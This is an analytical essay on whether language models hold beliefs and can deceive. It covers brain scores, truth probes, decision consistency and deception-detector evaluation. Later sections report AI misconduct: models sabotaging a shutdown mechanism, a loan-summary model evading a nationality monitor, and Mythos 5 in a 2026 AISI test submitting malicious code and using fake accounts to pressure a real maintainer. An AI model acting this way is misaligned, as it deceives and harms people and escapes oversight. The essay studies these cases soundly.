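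Similarities between language models and the brain are meant to strengthen this argument. Teoharie cites Kumar and colleagues (2024), who used the computations of single attention heads, the components that carry out attention in a transformer, to predict brain activity in people listening to stories. The heads of BERT predicted activity in language areas at least as well as static embeddings did, while an untrained BERT showed no such correspondence. Another example is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that researchers trained further on more than 10 million decisions from psychology experiments. Centaur was better than the original Llama at predicting brain activity in 94 people as they made decisions, although its training had included no brain data.

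Teoharie doesn't claim that language models have the whole human world model. You can learn from what someone tells you that it is raining, but not how to ride a bicycle.

The best reply is that the article's own definition requires a world model to guide behaviour as well as preserve structure, and similarity to the brain is evidence of shared structure at most. Millière and Buckner, who start from almost the same definition, also want evidence that a system's success depends on that structure. Researchers found such evidence for Othello-GPT when altering its representation of the board changed its moves, but the two brain studies provide only correlations.

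The argument also has an internal problem, because Teoharie says that the type of computation doesn't matter as long as it produces the right behaviour. If so, we have just as much reason to attribute a world model to a system that behaves the same way but is nothing like a brain, and the evidence from brain scans adds little support. The argument from behaviour is stronger on its own, since a system trained on what people write about the world will plausibly learn a good deal about the world.

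Even a complete success would not establish belief. Teoharie first says that a similar world model would probably not amount to genuine understanding, but later writes that language models copy our world model well enough to support the claim that they have "true understanding". The article gives no argument for the stronger claim.

### Functionalism and human psychology

Functionalists define a mental state by its role, meaning its causes, its effects and its interactions with other states. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that functionalism can't settle whether agents built around language models have beliefs until someone specifies the role that defines belief.

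One way to specify the role of a belief is through common sense, which says that people form beliefs from what they see and hear, and act on them to get what they want. *AI Wellbeing* argues that language agents fit this description well, because they are designed to use English sentences much as people use beliefs. The agent in the opening example might have a note in its memory that the file is in "Invoices", and consult the note when it needs the file. Whether the note plays the role of a belief depends on how the agent uses it, so similarity to the brain is irrelevant.

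Psychofunctionalism instead takes the role that defines belief from scientific psychology. Facts about human belief that common sense leaves out could then be part of what belief is. Shevlin describes one such account, by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018), on which people acquire beliefs automatically, feel bad when they meet evidence against them, and hold them more strongly over time if nothing disturbs them.

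Brain similarity is most relevant on this view. If a belief is whatever plays this role in people, evidence that a model processes information as people do is evidence that it could have beliefs. But the similarity has to involve the processes that make a human state a belief, not just those for understanding sentences. A more relevant study would record people's brain activity as they accept a claim, meet evidence against it, and either give it up or defend it. It would then test whether a model goes through the same steps.

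Psychofunctionalism also makes it hard to show that language models have beliefs. Shevlin thinks models are unlikely to meet Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's criteria, and *AI Wellbeing* accepts that a psychofunctionalist may deny beliefs to language agents because their internal workings are so different from ours. Similarity to the brain therefore matters most as evidence on a theory whose criteria for belief current language models probably don't meet.

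### How much should a brain score change anyone's mind?

The odds calculation used earlier for shared computation also works for belief. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose you think the probability that a certain model has beliefs is 0.30. The odds are then 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43.

Suppose researchers then find that the model predicts activity in the language areas, which has a probability of 0.9 if the model has beliefs and 0.8 if it doesn't. The new odds are

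0.43 × (0.9 / 0.8) = 0.48

which is a probability of 0.48 / 1.48, or about 0.33. The finding has barely changed your mind.

Static embeddings also predict activity in the language areas, and nobody thinks they have beliefs, so the figure of 0.8 may be weaker evidence of belief than it seems. Contextual models predict this activity better, so a defender of brain scores could require a score above that of any static embedding. But GPT-2 meets this standard in several studies, and few people would say it has beliefs.

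Now suppose researchers find a state inside the model that guides its answers and actions on some matter across many unrelated tasks, and that changes when the model receives new evidence. Suppose also that the probability of this finding is 0.7 if the model has beliefs and 0.1 if it doesn't. The odds that the model has beliefs then rise to 0.43 × 7, or about 3, and the probability to 0.75. Even if the model has beliefs, this finding is less likely than a good brain score, but it is much better evidence because researchers would rarely find such a state in a model without beliefs.

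Many weak findings could add up to strong evidence, but only if they were independent. Five independent findings as weak as the brain score would raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.44. But brain-score studies are far from independent, because they often share recordings and models, and the same word meanings may explain much of each result.

The right probabilities also depend on the theory of belief. An interpretationist who has already tested the model's behaviour thoroughly should treat a brain score as equally likely whether or not the model has beliefs, and so keep the probability that it has them at 0.30. A psychofunctionalist could reasonably give much more weight to similarity between the processes by which the model and people accept and revise claims.

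### Would a low score show that a model has no beliefs?

The same method also applies when a finding fails to appear. Each calculation in the table starts from a probability of 0.30, and all the numbers are again invented.

| Finding | Probability if the model has beliefs | Probability if it has none | Belief after the finding | Belief if the finding is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts activity in language areas | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
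| Has a state that guides behaviour across tasks and responds to evidence | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Uses the same mechanism for belief as people do | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.26 |

In the first row, a low score lowers the probability by more than a high score raises it, because a low score would be more surprising. But even after a low score, the probability is 0.18, well above zero. The row is also based on the assumption that nine out of ten systems with beliefs would predict human brain activity. That proportion may be far too high if very different mechanisms can produce beliefs.

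Vision shows that different mechanisms can produce the same ability. Shevlin points out that vertebrates have a different type of light-detecting cell from insects and molluscs, and that light changes the voltage of the two types in opposite directions. He also imagines aliens with industry, art and complex relationships, but perhaps without anything like our hunger, pain or moods. It would be hard to make sense of their behaviour without attributing beliefs and desires to them, however little their brains resembled ours.

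If only a fifth of systems with beliefs use the human mechanism, as in the third row of the table, finding that mechanism in a model would be strong evidence of belief, but failing to find it would lower the probability of belief only from 0.30 to 0.26.

Some mental concepts are less flexible. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, but they can still do tasks for which others use it, such as working out how an object would look if it were rotated. Psychologists conclude that these people do the tasks without imagery, not that they have a different kind of imagery. Shevlin calls concepts that depend on a particular mechanism "deep", and suggests that belief is "shallower". A psychofunctionalist would disagree, and should give more weight to evidence that a model's mechanism differs from the brain's. A low brain score may not be such evidence, because it can also result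 from noisy recordings or too little data.

### Accepting and rejecting attributions of belief

The wider debate about whether models have mental states depends very little on brain scores. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that models have rich internal representations but denies that they have unified beliefs or intentions. It recommends using words such as "belief" only for carefully specified functional roles. Others compare a chatbot's beliefs to those of a character in a play, which help the audience follow the plot although the character doesn't exist. Shevlin objects that the real beliefs of an actor or author explain why the character makes sense, and it is unclear what would explain this for a chatbot if the model has no mental states at all.

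Cappelen and Dever (2025), as summarised by Millière and Buckner, are at the other extreme. They argue that users can see that a chatbot answers their questions, and that answering is an action that makes sense only if the one answering has beliefs and intentions. Anyone who accepts that chatbots answer questions therefore has reason to accept that chatbots have beliefs and intentions. A sceptic will reply that the chatbot only produces text that would count as an answer if a person had written it.

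*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defends a position between these extremes. It examines two common arguments against attributing mental states to models and finds neither decisive.

The first argument is that models fail at small variations of tasks they seemed to have mastered. These failures don't always show that an ability is missing. Early models struggled to count the letters in "strawberry" partly because they receive words in chunks rather than as individual letters. People make systematic mistakes too. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, without noticing that it was Noah's ark.

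The second argument is that a model's origins or workings already explain its behaviour, since it is "just" predicting the next word or multiplying matrices. But neurons explain what people do, and few conclude that people have no beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues add that "it predicts the next word" explains any output equally well, so it doesn't help predict which tasks a model can do. They allow that the argument is stronger against claims of consciousness, because models learn from text in which people describe their experiences, and this may fully explain why models produce similar descriptions.

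Their own view, "modest inflationism", is that people may attribute beliefs and desires to models in an undemanding sense while remaining cautious about consciousness. They use Fodor's account of belief as an example. Even if it omits much of what human belief involves, it may describe a simpler kind of mental state, which they call "F-belief". A model that meets Fodor's conditions has F-beliefs. They answer the objection that this is true merely by definition by saying that F-belief is a real kind of mental state, not an arbitrary label.

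This is a reasonable defence of modest attributions, as long as people remember which sense of "belief" they are using. A person's belief usually lasts from one conversation to the next, and an F-belief need not. *Deflating Deflationism* also starts from the premise that people's widespread tendency to attribute mental states to models is some evidence that the models have them. This premise is weaker. Shevlin, who co-wrote the paper, observes that companies design chatbots to seem human. People would probably attribute mental states to such chatbots whether or not the chatbots had any.

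### Belief as a matter of degree

Several of these philosophers doubt that every system either has beliefs or lacks them. Goldstein and Levinstein note that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some conditions for representation to a slight degree, and language models meet them to a much higher degree. Schwitzgebel allows for in-between cases when a system has some of the relevant dispositions but not others.

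Human beliefs vary too. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they often fail to work out what else would have to be true, such as where the real relative has gone. Shevlin cites the suggestion that such delusions lie between belief and imagination. He proposes describing belief-like states along several dimensions, such as how they respond to evidence, how much other information they combine with to produce conclusions, and how much emotion they involve. A language model might combine a new fact with a lot of other information but lose it when the conversation ends.

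On a graded view, a single probability that a model "has beliefs" is too crude, because belief has several dimensions and each needs its own evidence. A brain score does not measure degree of belief. Two models whose scores both reach 60% of the noise ceiling could differ completely in whether they change their answers when the evidence changes.

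## What do direct tests say about whether models have beliefs?

Most brain scores compare a model with people who are reading or listening, regardless of what those people believe. Researchers can also test a model for beliefs directly, either by looking for an internal state that functions as a belief or by checking whether the model's decisions are consistent with each other in the way a believer's would be.

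### Four standards for an internal belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for calling a state inside a model belief-like, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees. Brain correspondence meets none of them, though it comes closer to some than to others.

*Accuracy.* On settled questions that the model should get right, the state should mostly mark true statements as true, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. For example, it should mark "Paris is in France" as true. An encoding model receives no information about whether the sentences are true, so a brain score doesn't test accuracy.

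Coherence requires that a state that marks "Paris is in France" as true also mark "Paris is not in France" as false. Brain scores may hardly reflect the difference between these sentences, because "not" is a function word, and Kauf and colleagues found that function words contribute little to the score.

*Uniformity* requires the same code for true and false to work across topics, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, because researchers could not easily read a code that changed with the topic. Brain correspondence comes closer to meeting this requirement, since a good encoding model uses the same weights to predict brain activity from the language model's activations on new topics. But those weights don't classify statements as true or false.

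*Use* means that the state should guide what the model does. Suppose a model is asked to choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain, and it picks the umbrella. Researchers then push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now picks the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state. Merlin and Toneva also intervened on models, by removing whatever predicted brain activity, but they tested the effect on linguistic tasks, not on what the models took to be true.

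Herrmann and Levinstein looked for internal states partly because they thought the behaviour of language models offered too little evidence, since models did no long-term planning and nobody could pay them for honest forecasts. Researchers have since got much more evidence from behaviour than this view suggests.

### Predicting decisions from a single degree of belief

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether everything a model says and decides about a case fits a single degree of belief. They used nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and 500 cases in each of three domains:

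- the profile of a patient who may have chronic kidney disease;
- the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, with a question about one particular player;
- the description of a social science experiment, with a question about which of two groups had the higher average result.

They asked for 16 separate answers about every case. Three were reports of how likely something was: a number, a choice between five ranges, and a choice on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One simply asked, for example, whether to screen the patient. The rest put the decision in one of three ways:

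- Screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one.
- Decide whether to take a bet that wins 2 points if the patient is sick and loses 1 point if not.

All three require the same decision. If *p* is the probability of disease, a bet that wins *r* points or loses 1 has an expected value of *rp* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). With *r* = 2, the threshold is one third. Smolin and Wilder also used *r* values of 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

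They then assumed that one number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. This is the model's degree of belief. Numerical reports should scatter around *z*, and the probability of a "yes" should follow

logit *P*(yes) = α + β logit(*z*)

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and α and β are constants fitted separately for each decision. They required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a "yes" more likely. Without such restrictions, a flexible enough formula could fit almost any behaviour.

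After fitting the constants on one set of cases, they estimated *z* for new cases from the three likelihood reports and predicted the 13 decisions. They also estimated *z* from the decisions and predicted the reports. For the most capable models, the predictions put about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained about 60% to 90% of the variance. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not improve the predictions. They also stayed accurate for a domain or a way of posing the decision that was not used in the fitting.

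For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. You can therefore learn most of what can be predicted about such a model's decisions by asking it how likely something is.

Weaker models did much worse. Their decisions followed *z* only loosely, and their thresholds were often far from the ones in the instructions. They also answered equivalent questions differently, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision when it was worded differently. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models have something like degrees of belief, but don't hold them as probabilities. GPT-5.6 Terra showed little sign of these problems.

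Another result raises the question of what has the belief. For each of 30 cases per domain, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote five separate pieces of reasoning and gave five probabilities after each. Typically, about half the variation in a model's probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model can therefore reach different degrees of belief about the same patient in two conversations, although its degree of belief in one is still some evidence of its degree of belief in the other.

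Smolin and Wilder limit their conclusion to predictive usefulness, and accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that models have beliefs. A sceptic might point to a kidney-risk calculator, which computes one probability and could apply every threshold correctly. The models also wrote out their reasoning before each answer, so their consistency may come from estimating a probability in the text each time and then applying the rule. In the main test, a model never receives new evidence about a case it has already judged, although most accounts require beliefs to respond to evidence. For an interpretationist, these results are still much better evidence of belief than any brain score.

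### How a truth probe works

If one number predicts what a model decides, there may be a state inside the model that carries it. Truth probes look for such a state. Researchers collect statements known to be true or false, run them through the model, and record the activations *h* at one layer, usually for the final token. They then fit weights *w* so that

*P*(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*·(*h* − μ)))

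comes close to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, where μ is the average activation. The weights define a "truth direction", and statements further along it count as more probably true. Like an encoding model, a probe of this kind is a regression on a model's activations, but it predicts truth where an encoding model predicts brain activity.

The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that gets everything backwards scores 0.

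*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses a toy setting to explain why a system trained to predict words might represent truth. Each training text makes two claims, and if the first is true, the second usually is too. A model that represents whether the first claim is true can therefore predict the second one better. But in natural text, truth also correlates with style, topic and how often people repeat a claim, so a probe may detect any of these instead.

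The early probes had this problem. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe that separated true from false statements very well. Levinstein and Herrmann then noticed that the data contained sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but none such as "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negations, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Burns and colleagues (2022) had instead searched for a direction that was coherent across statements and their negations, but this doesn't single out truth, because other properties of statements, such as being believed by most Westerners, are also roughly coherent.

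Marks and Tegmark found directions that worked across more topics and sentence structures. They also tested whether the model uses these directions, by altering activations along them and checking whether its judgement of a statement changed. But the directions for positive and negative statements about cities seemed to differ.

### What recent probes detect

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) explains much of the trouble with negation. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on affirmative sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" classified such sentences almost perfectly from layer 4 on. But between layers 4 and 10 they got negated sentences almost entirely backwards, with an AUROC near 0. By the middle layers they classified both kinds well. The model apparently separates truth from the wording of a sentence only after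 some processing, so a probe at an early layer can score well on affirmative sentences without detecting truth.

Even in later layers, probes trained on single facts did badly on harder statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, and probes trained on one-step arithmetic did badly on two-step arithmetic. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

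Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether probes could still separate true sentences from false ones when the wording changed but the content didn't. They added typos, changed the word order or translated the sentences into French and Spanish. They also negated sentences and reversed the labels to match. True and false became harder to separate as the text became less like ordinary training text, even for questions that the model had answered correctly on a benchmark. They had trained the probes on the altered sentences too, so the problem wasn't just that the probes failed to transfer to new wording. The model's own verdicts of true or false also became less reliable. A coherent belief should stay the same when a sentence is rephrased, and these models fell short of that.

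A probe can also score high because of features of the statements themselves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every score with a floor, the score achievable from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, the score achievable from the full input. The ceiling is similar to the noise ceiling of a brain score, and the floor serves the same purpose as sentence length and position in the reanalyses of brain data. In one of Garg's experiments, a probe's *R*² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe's score was still about four fifths of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

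Garg also revisited four influential probing studies, one of them about truth, and compared each study's results with a baseline computed from the input text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, while the input text largely explained others. Even a probe that beats such a baseline may be detecting something that accompanies truth rather than truth itself.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that probes were detecting more than a model's confidence in its answer. The paper compares probes with stated confidence in fifteen models, using only the half of the questions on which each model was most confident. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, 39% of these confident answers were wrong. The probes were better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones in every model, by a median of 0.18 or 0.30 in AUROC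 depending on the type of probe.

This could help people catch a model's errors, but it is ambiguous evidence of belief. The model may represent the right answer and output a different one. Or the probe, which was trained on labels for truth, may have found features that correlate with truth but that the model doesn't use to represent it. If a model held a false belief, a probe that tracked the truth would be wrong about what the model believed.

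von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three tests in which truth and a rival property pull in opposite directions:

- *Likelihood.* The prompt contains wrongly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, so that the false answer becomes the more probable one.
- *A character's belief.* The prompt gives the model a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
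- *Compliance.* The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks this instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

Eight existing probes for truth, lying or deception each failed at least one of the three tests, but a new probe passed them all. Its training data included answers that conflicted with instructions, which helped it distinguish truth from compliance. The earlier failures therefore came at least partly from the training data, and don't show that the models had no usable representation of truth. Passing the three tests doesn't rule out other explanations, however. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief, which matters most when context or role-play changes what a model seems to believe.

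A model can also meet one of the standards of uniformity and use without meeting the other. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including facts about the world, logic and fiction. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others, but they did little better than guessing when a model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the data worked in every case, so a general truth direction exists.

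Ying and colleagues then pushed a model's activations along different directions and measured how strongly it favoured right answers over wrong ones. Most directions specific to one domain helped slightly, whereas the general direction made the model slightly worse. They therefore found no helpful use for the most uniform representation. They point out that their test used only factual questions, which suits the specific directions, and the effects were small. But a belief in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense would need a single state to be both uniform across domains and used by the model.

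### Keeping a log of what a model thinks

A truth probe classifies statements that someone has chosen as true or false. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) sets a more ambitious goal called thought logging. A system would read another's internal states and list its propositional attitudes as they change. These are attitudes towards a claim, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win.

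The log has to identify both the claim and the system's attitude toward it, and a brain score identifies neither. A system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or might aim to cause one, and the difference is crucial for safety.

Chalmers argues that existing methods do only part of what is needed to detect beliefs in a model. A probe usually has to be trained separately for each claim, and someone has to know the right answers in advance. Feng and colleagues (2024) got further by finding names and countries separately and then detecting which belong together, as in "Greg lives in Italy". Sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many simpler features, can find concepts that nobody specified, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but a concept isn't a claim. A model's written reasoning does contain claims, though it can be an inaccurate account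 of what produced the answer.

Editing a model's "beliefs" can change some related outputs but not others. Researchers altered the part of a model that stored the location of the Eiffel Tower, so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The model then recommended flying to Rome to see it. But given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who came to believe the tower was in Rome would normally make the connection in both directions.

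Chalmers defines "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have when it represents one temperature and aims at another. Researchers can therefore pursue the project without first settling whether models have minds, but a successful log wouldn't by itself show that a model has beliefs in the ordinary sense.

### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal methods are too fragile to identify beliefs without careful study of behaviour. They raise the familiar worry that "true" overlaps with "reasonable" or "widely believed by experts". Their more original argument uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it.

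A hiker who packs for rain may accept that it will rain without believing it, and she would refuse to bet on it. Her acceptance applies only to packing, whereas a belief should stay the same across tasks and change with the evidence. Yet, like a belief, her acceptance guides what she does, has to fit with her other plans, and could concern any subject. Friedman and Duede conclude that a state could meet the criteria for belief and still be only an acceptance, and that a probe is too coarse to distinguish the two.

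Friedman and Duede compare research on language models with neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation, and that one has to see birds fly before asking what feathers contribute. Friedman and Duede propose varying a model's training, prompt, available tools and earlier conversation, and observing what changes. They don't reject studying a model's internals, but think its behaviour has to be studied first.

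Their criticism applies best to a probe tested on one kind of statement in one setting. It applies less well to the tests by von Klinski and colleagues, who deliberately varied the context. Researchers could similarly vary the stakes when testing a probe.

Smolin and Wilder's experiment comes close to the hiker's bet. The models made decisions about the same patient, framed both as screening and as a bet, with payoffs from 2 to 19 points, and a single degree of belief predicted the strongest models' decisions throughout. An acceptance tied to one task would not have produced this consistency. But the stakes were only described in a prompt, and the models are not known to care about losing points.

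A stronger test would combine the two approaches. Researchers would look for an internal state that varies with *z* across cases, alter it, and check whether the screening decision, the bet and the stated probability all change together.

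## Can brain similarity support calling a model's behaviour intentional or deceptive?

A model could have beliefs and never deceive anyone, because deception also requires an intention. In 2023 Ward and colleagues proposed a formal definition of deception that applies to AI systems. An agent A deceives another agent B about a claim if:

1. A intentionally causes B to believe the claim;
2. the claim is false;
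3. A does not believe it.

A car dealer deceives a buyer if he tells her the brakes are new, knowing they are old, so that she will pay more. The third condition also covers a dealer who never checked the brakes and has no view about them. This matters for language models, which may produce a confident claim without a settled belief about it. But deception also requires an intention. A stopped clock has no beliefs and can make people think it is noon, but it doesn't deceive them because it has no intentions.

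An evaluator who wants to show that a model deceived someone therefore has several things to establish.

| Part of the definition | What an evaluator must show | Does a brain score help? |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is false | What the facts are | No |
| B believes the claim because of A | That B has the belief, and would not have had it without A's action | No |
| A intended this | That A acted for the sake of B's belief, and would have acted differently if the action could not affect it | Very little |
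| A does not believe the claim | That A's decisions, other answers or internal states don't treat the claim as true | No |

A brain score is slightly relevant to intention because trying to change what someone believes requires representing their beliefs in some way. The study of "expert" models suggested that models carry some social information related to the brain's social regions. Deception requires the ability to represent another's beliefs, but having that ability is no sign of deception, since an honest car dealer also has to think about what a buyer believes to explain the brakes clearly.

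A brain score also describes a model as a whole, so it can't show whether the model is being deceptive in a particular conversation. A model that answers one user truthfully and misleads the next has the same score in both conversations.

Researchers could get around this problem by recording people's brain activity while they lie and comparing it with a model's activations while it deceives. But they would first need to know which of the model's statements were deceptive, and establishing that is the main difficulty.

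### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

A deception detector is a method for telling when an AI system is deceiving someone, for example a probe on its activations. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks such examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to produce a false belief to achieve a goal.

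Much misleading behaviour does not depend on expectations about what others will believe. A stick insect fools predators by its shape. An opossum instinctively plays dead when it feels threatened. A dog that has learned that whining gets the door opened may whine as if it needed the toilet, then go out and play in the garden. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, bets as she does because of what she expects her opponent to believe.

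To find out whether the dog is more like the opossum or the poker player, Smith and colleagues suggest watching what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining as before, it has probably learned a habit and isn't thinking about the owner's beliefs.

Language models raise the same question. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model misleads Alice, but probably by reflex, not to make her believe anything. In a harder case, a model summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decision. Training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model came to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide what it was doing, or just acquired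 a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues would guess that it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they say that only further investigation could settle the question.

Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model is being deceptive. Most chatbots are trained to be honest, so researchers who want examples of deception often give the model a fictional scenario that encourages it. If the model treats the scenario as a script, its lines are no more deceptive than those of an actor playing a swindler, and a detector trained on them as examples of deception learns to recognise acting instead. MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, contains examples of this kind.

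A prompt can also change what a model believes. Suppose a model says in one conversation that a bridge is open. In another, the prompt includes a forged news report that the bridge has closed, and the model tells the user to take a different route. An evaluator comparing the two answers might conclude that the model lied in the second conversation, when it may only have believed the report. Smith and colleagues found that prompts sometimes appear to alter a model's beliefs in this way.

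Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. Researchers could look for lies, meaning statements the model believes to be false, without judging its intentions, but they would still have to find out what the model believes. They could take the labels from the model's written reasoning, an approach that Smith and colleagues consider sound for the models of 2025 but perhaps not for later ones. They could also train a model to deceive, but they would still have to investigate its beliefs and motives as they would any other model's.

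Smith and colleagues argue for distinguishing strategic deception from simpler faults, though it might seem easier to try to detect everything misleading. They say that simpler faults, such as a chatbot's habit of flattering its users, show up in ordinary tests, and developers can then correct them in training. A strategically deceptive model might behave well whenever someone was testing it, so a detector is most needed for strategic deception, which is also the hardest to label.

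### Evidence for scheming

Similar doubts apply to research on scheming, in which a model deceives people to get around their tests or controls. Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. In the best-known failure, the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and concluded that many of the signs he had taken for sentences followed prompts from the teachers. Summerfield and colleagues think researchers studying scheming make the same mistakes: they are too ready to find human traits, rely on anecdotes, and describe behaviour in mental terms that the evidence doesn't justify.

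Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list nine technical challenges for research that describes AI failures in human terms, and give twelve recommendations. They don't object to the human terms as such. They ask for less support for a claim about what a model does than for a claim about what inside the model causes that behaviour.

One of their examples is a report by Schlatter and colleagues that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when the prompt told them to allow it, which looks like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then found that much of this behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and from the models' incentive to finish their task. The models did interfere with the shutdown, but explaining this as a wish to survive overlooked these more ordinary causes.

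The measurements can also be unreliable. Researchers often use one language model to judge another's answers. Gupta and colleagues rescored a fixed set of answers from models that narrow training had supposedly made broadly harmful, using different judges and cut-offs. The share scored as harmful ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a Llama model only on unpopular aesthetic tastes, and the judge still counted about 6% of its coherent answers as misaligned.

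They also checked DeceptionBench, a test whose labels reportedly agreed with human judgement 97.1% of the time. 18% of its scenarios lacked the information needed to tell what was true. In those scenarios, an evaluator can't establish even that the claim is false, which should be the easiest part of the definition to check.

Gupta and colleagues also warn against treating a correlation between a model's internal states and a human concept as evidence of a cause. A probe trained to find deception may react to villains, high stakes or a negative tone. A brain score is even weaker evidence, because nobody has fitted it to deception.

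### The UK test of July 2026

Some of these problems don't arise when a model deceives without being told to play a deceiver. The most closely studied case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

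*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's analysis of the most serious run, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer was a real person, but the model referred to its targets as "personas", apparently meaning they were part of the exercise. The code was never accepted, and Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). AISI (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

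How to describe what the model did depends partly on whether it took the maintainer for a real person. In August, AISI's researchers did not yet know "to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test scenario", as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes them. The answer is easier to guess in some separate incidents that Anthropic investigated, because Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected it. Mythos 5 had not been told this in AISI's test.

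Järviniemi and colleagues tried to find out by replaying the run with added information. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. With each edited summary, they let the model carry on for up to 50 turns in some runs, with another system generating the responses so that nothing reached the internet. In other runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

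With about four additions, Mythos 5's output stated more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the test. But the model continued to attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When a section telling it not to attack was also added, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

These results count against the simplest explanation, that Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated. If it had believed that, evidence that he was real should have made it stop. The model also wasn't just ignoring the summary, because the instruction not to attack stopped it in the other 22 runs. It responded far more reliably to that instruction than to the facts that made the instruction necessary.

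However, the maintainer in the replays really was simulated, so there is another possible explanation. A model that noticed something artificial about the responses might have carried on because it correctly thought that nobody would be hurt, and still have answered questions from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these comparisons for this reason. They think the problem is small for Mythos 5 because, in a separate set of simulated challenges, it described its tool results as fabricated in fewer than 10% of runs. But this evidence comes from the model's own reasoning, and they acknowledge that they can't verify it.

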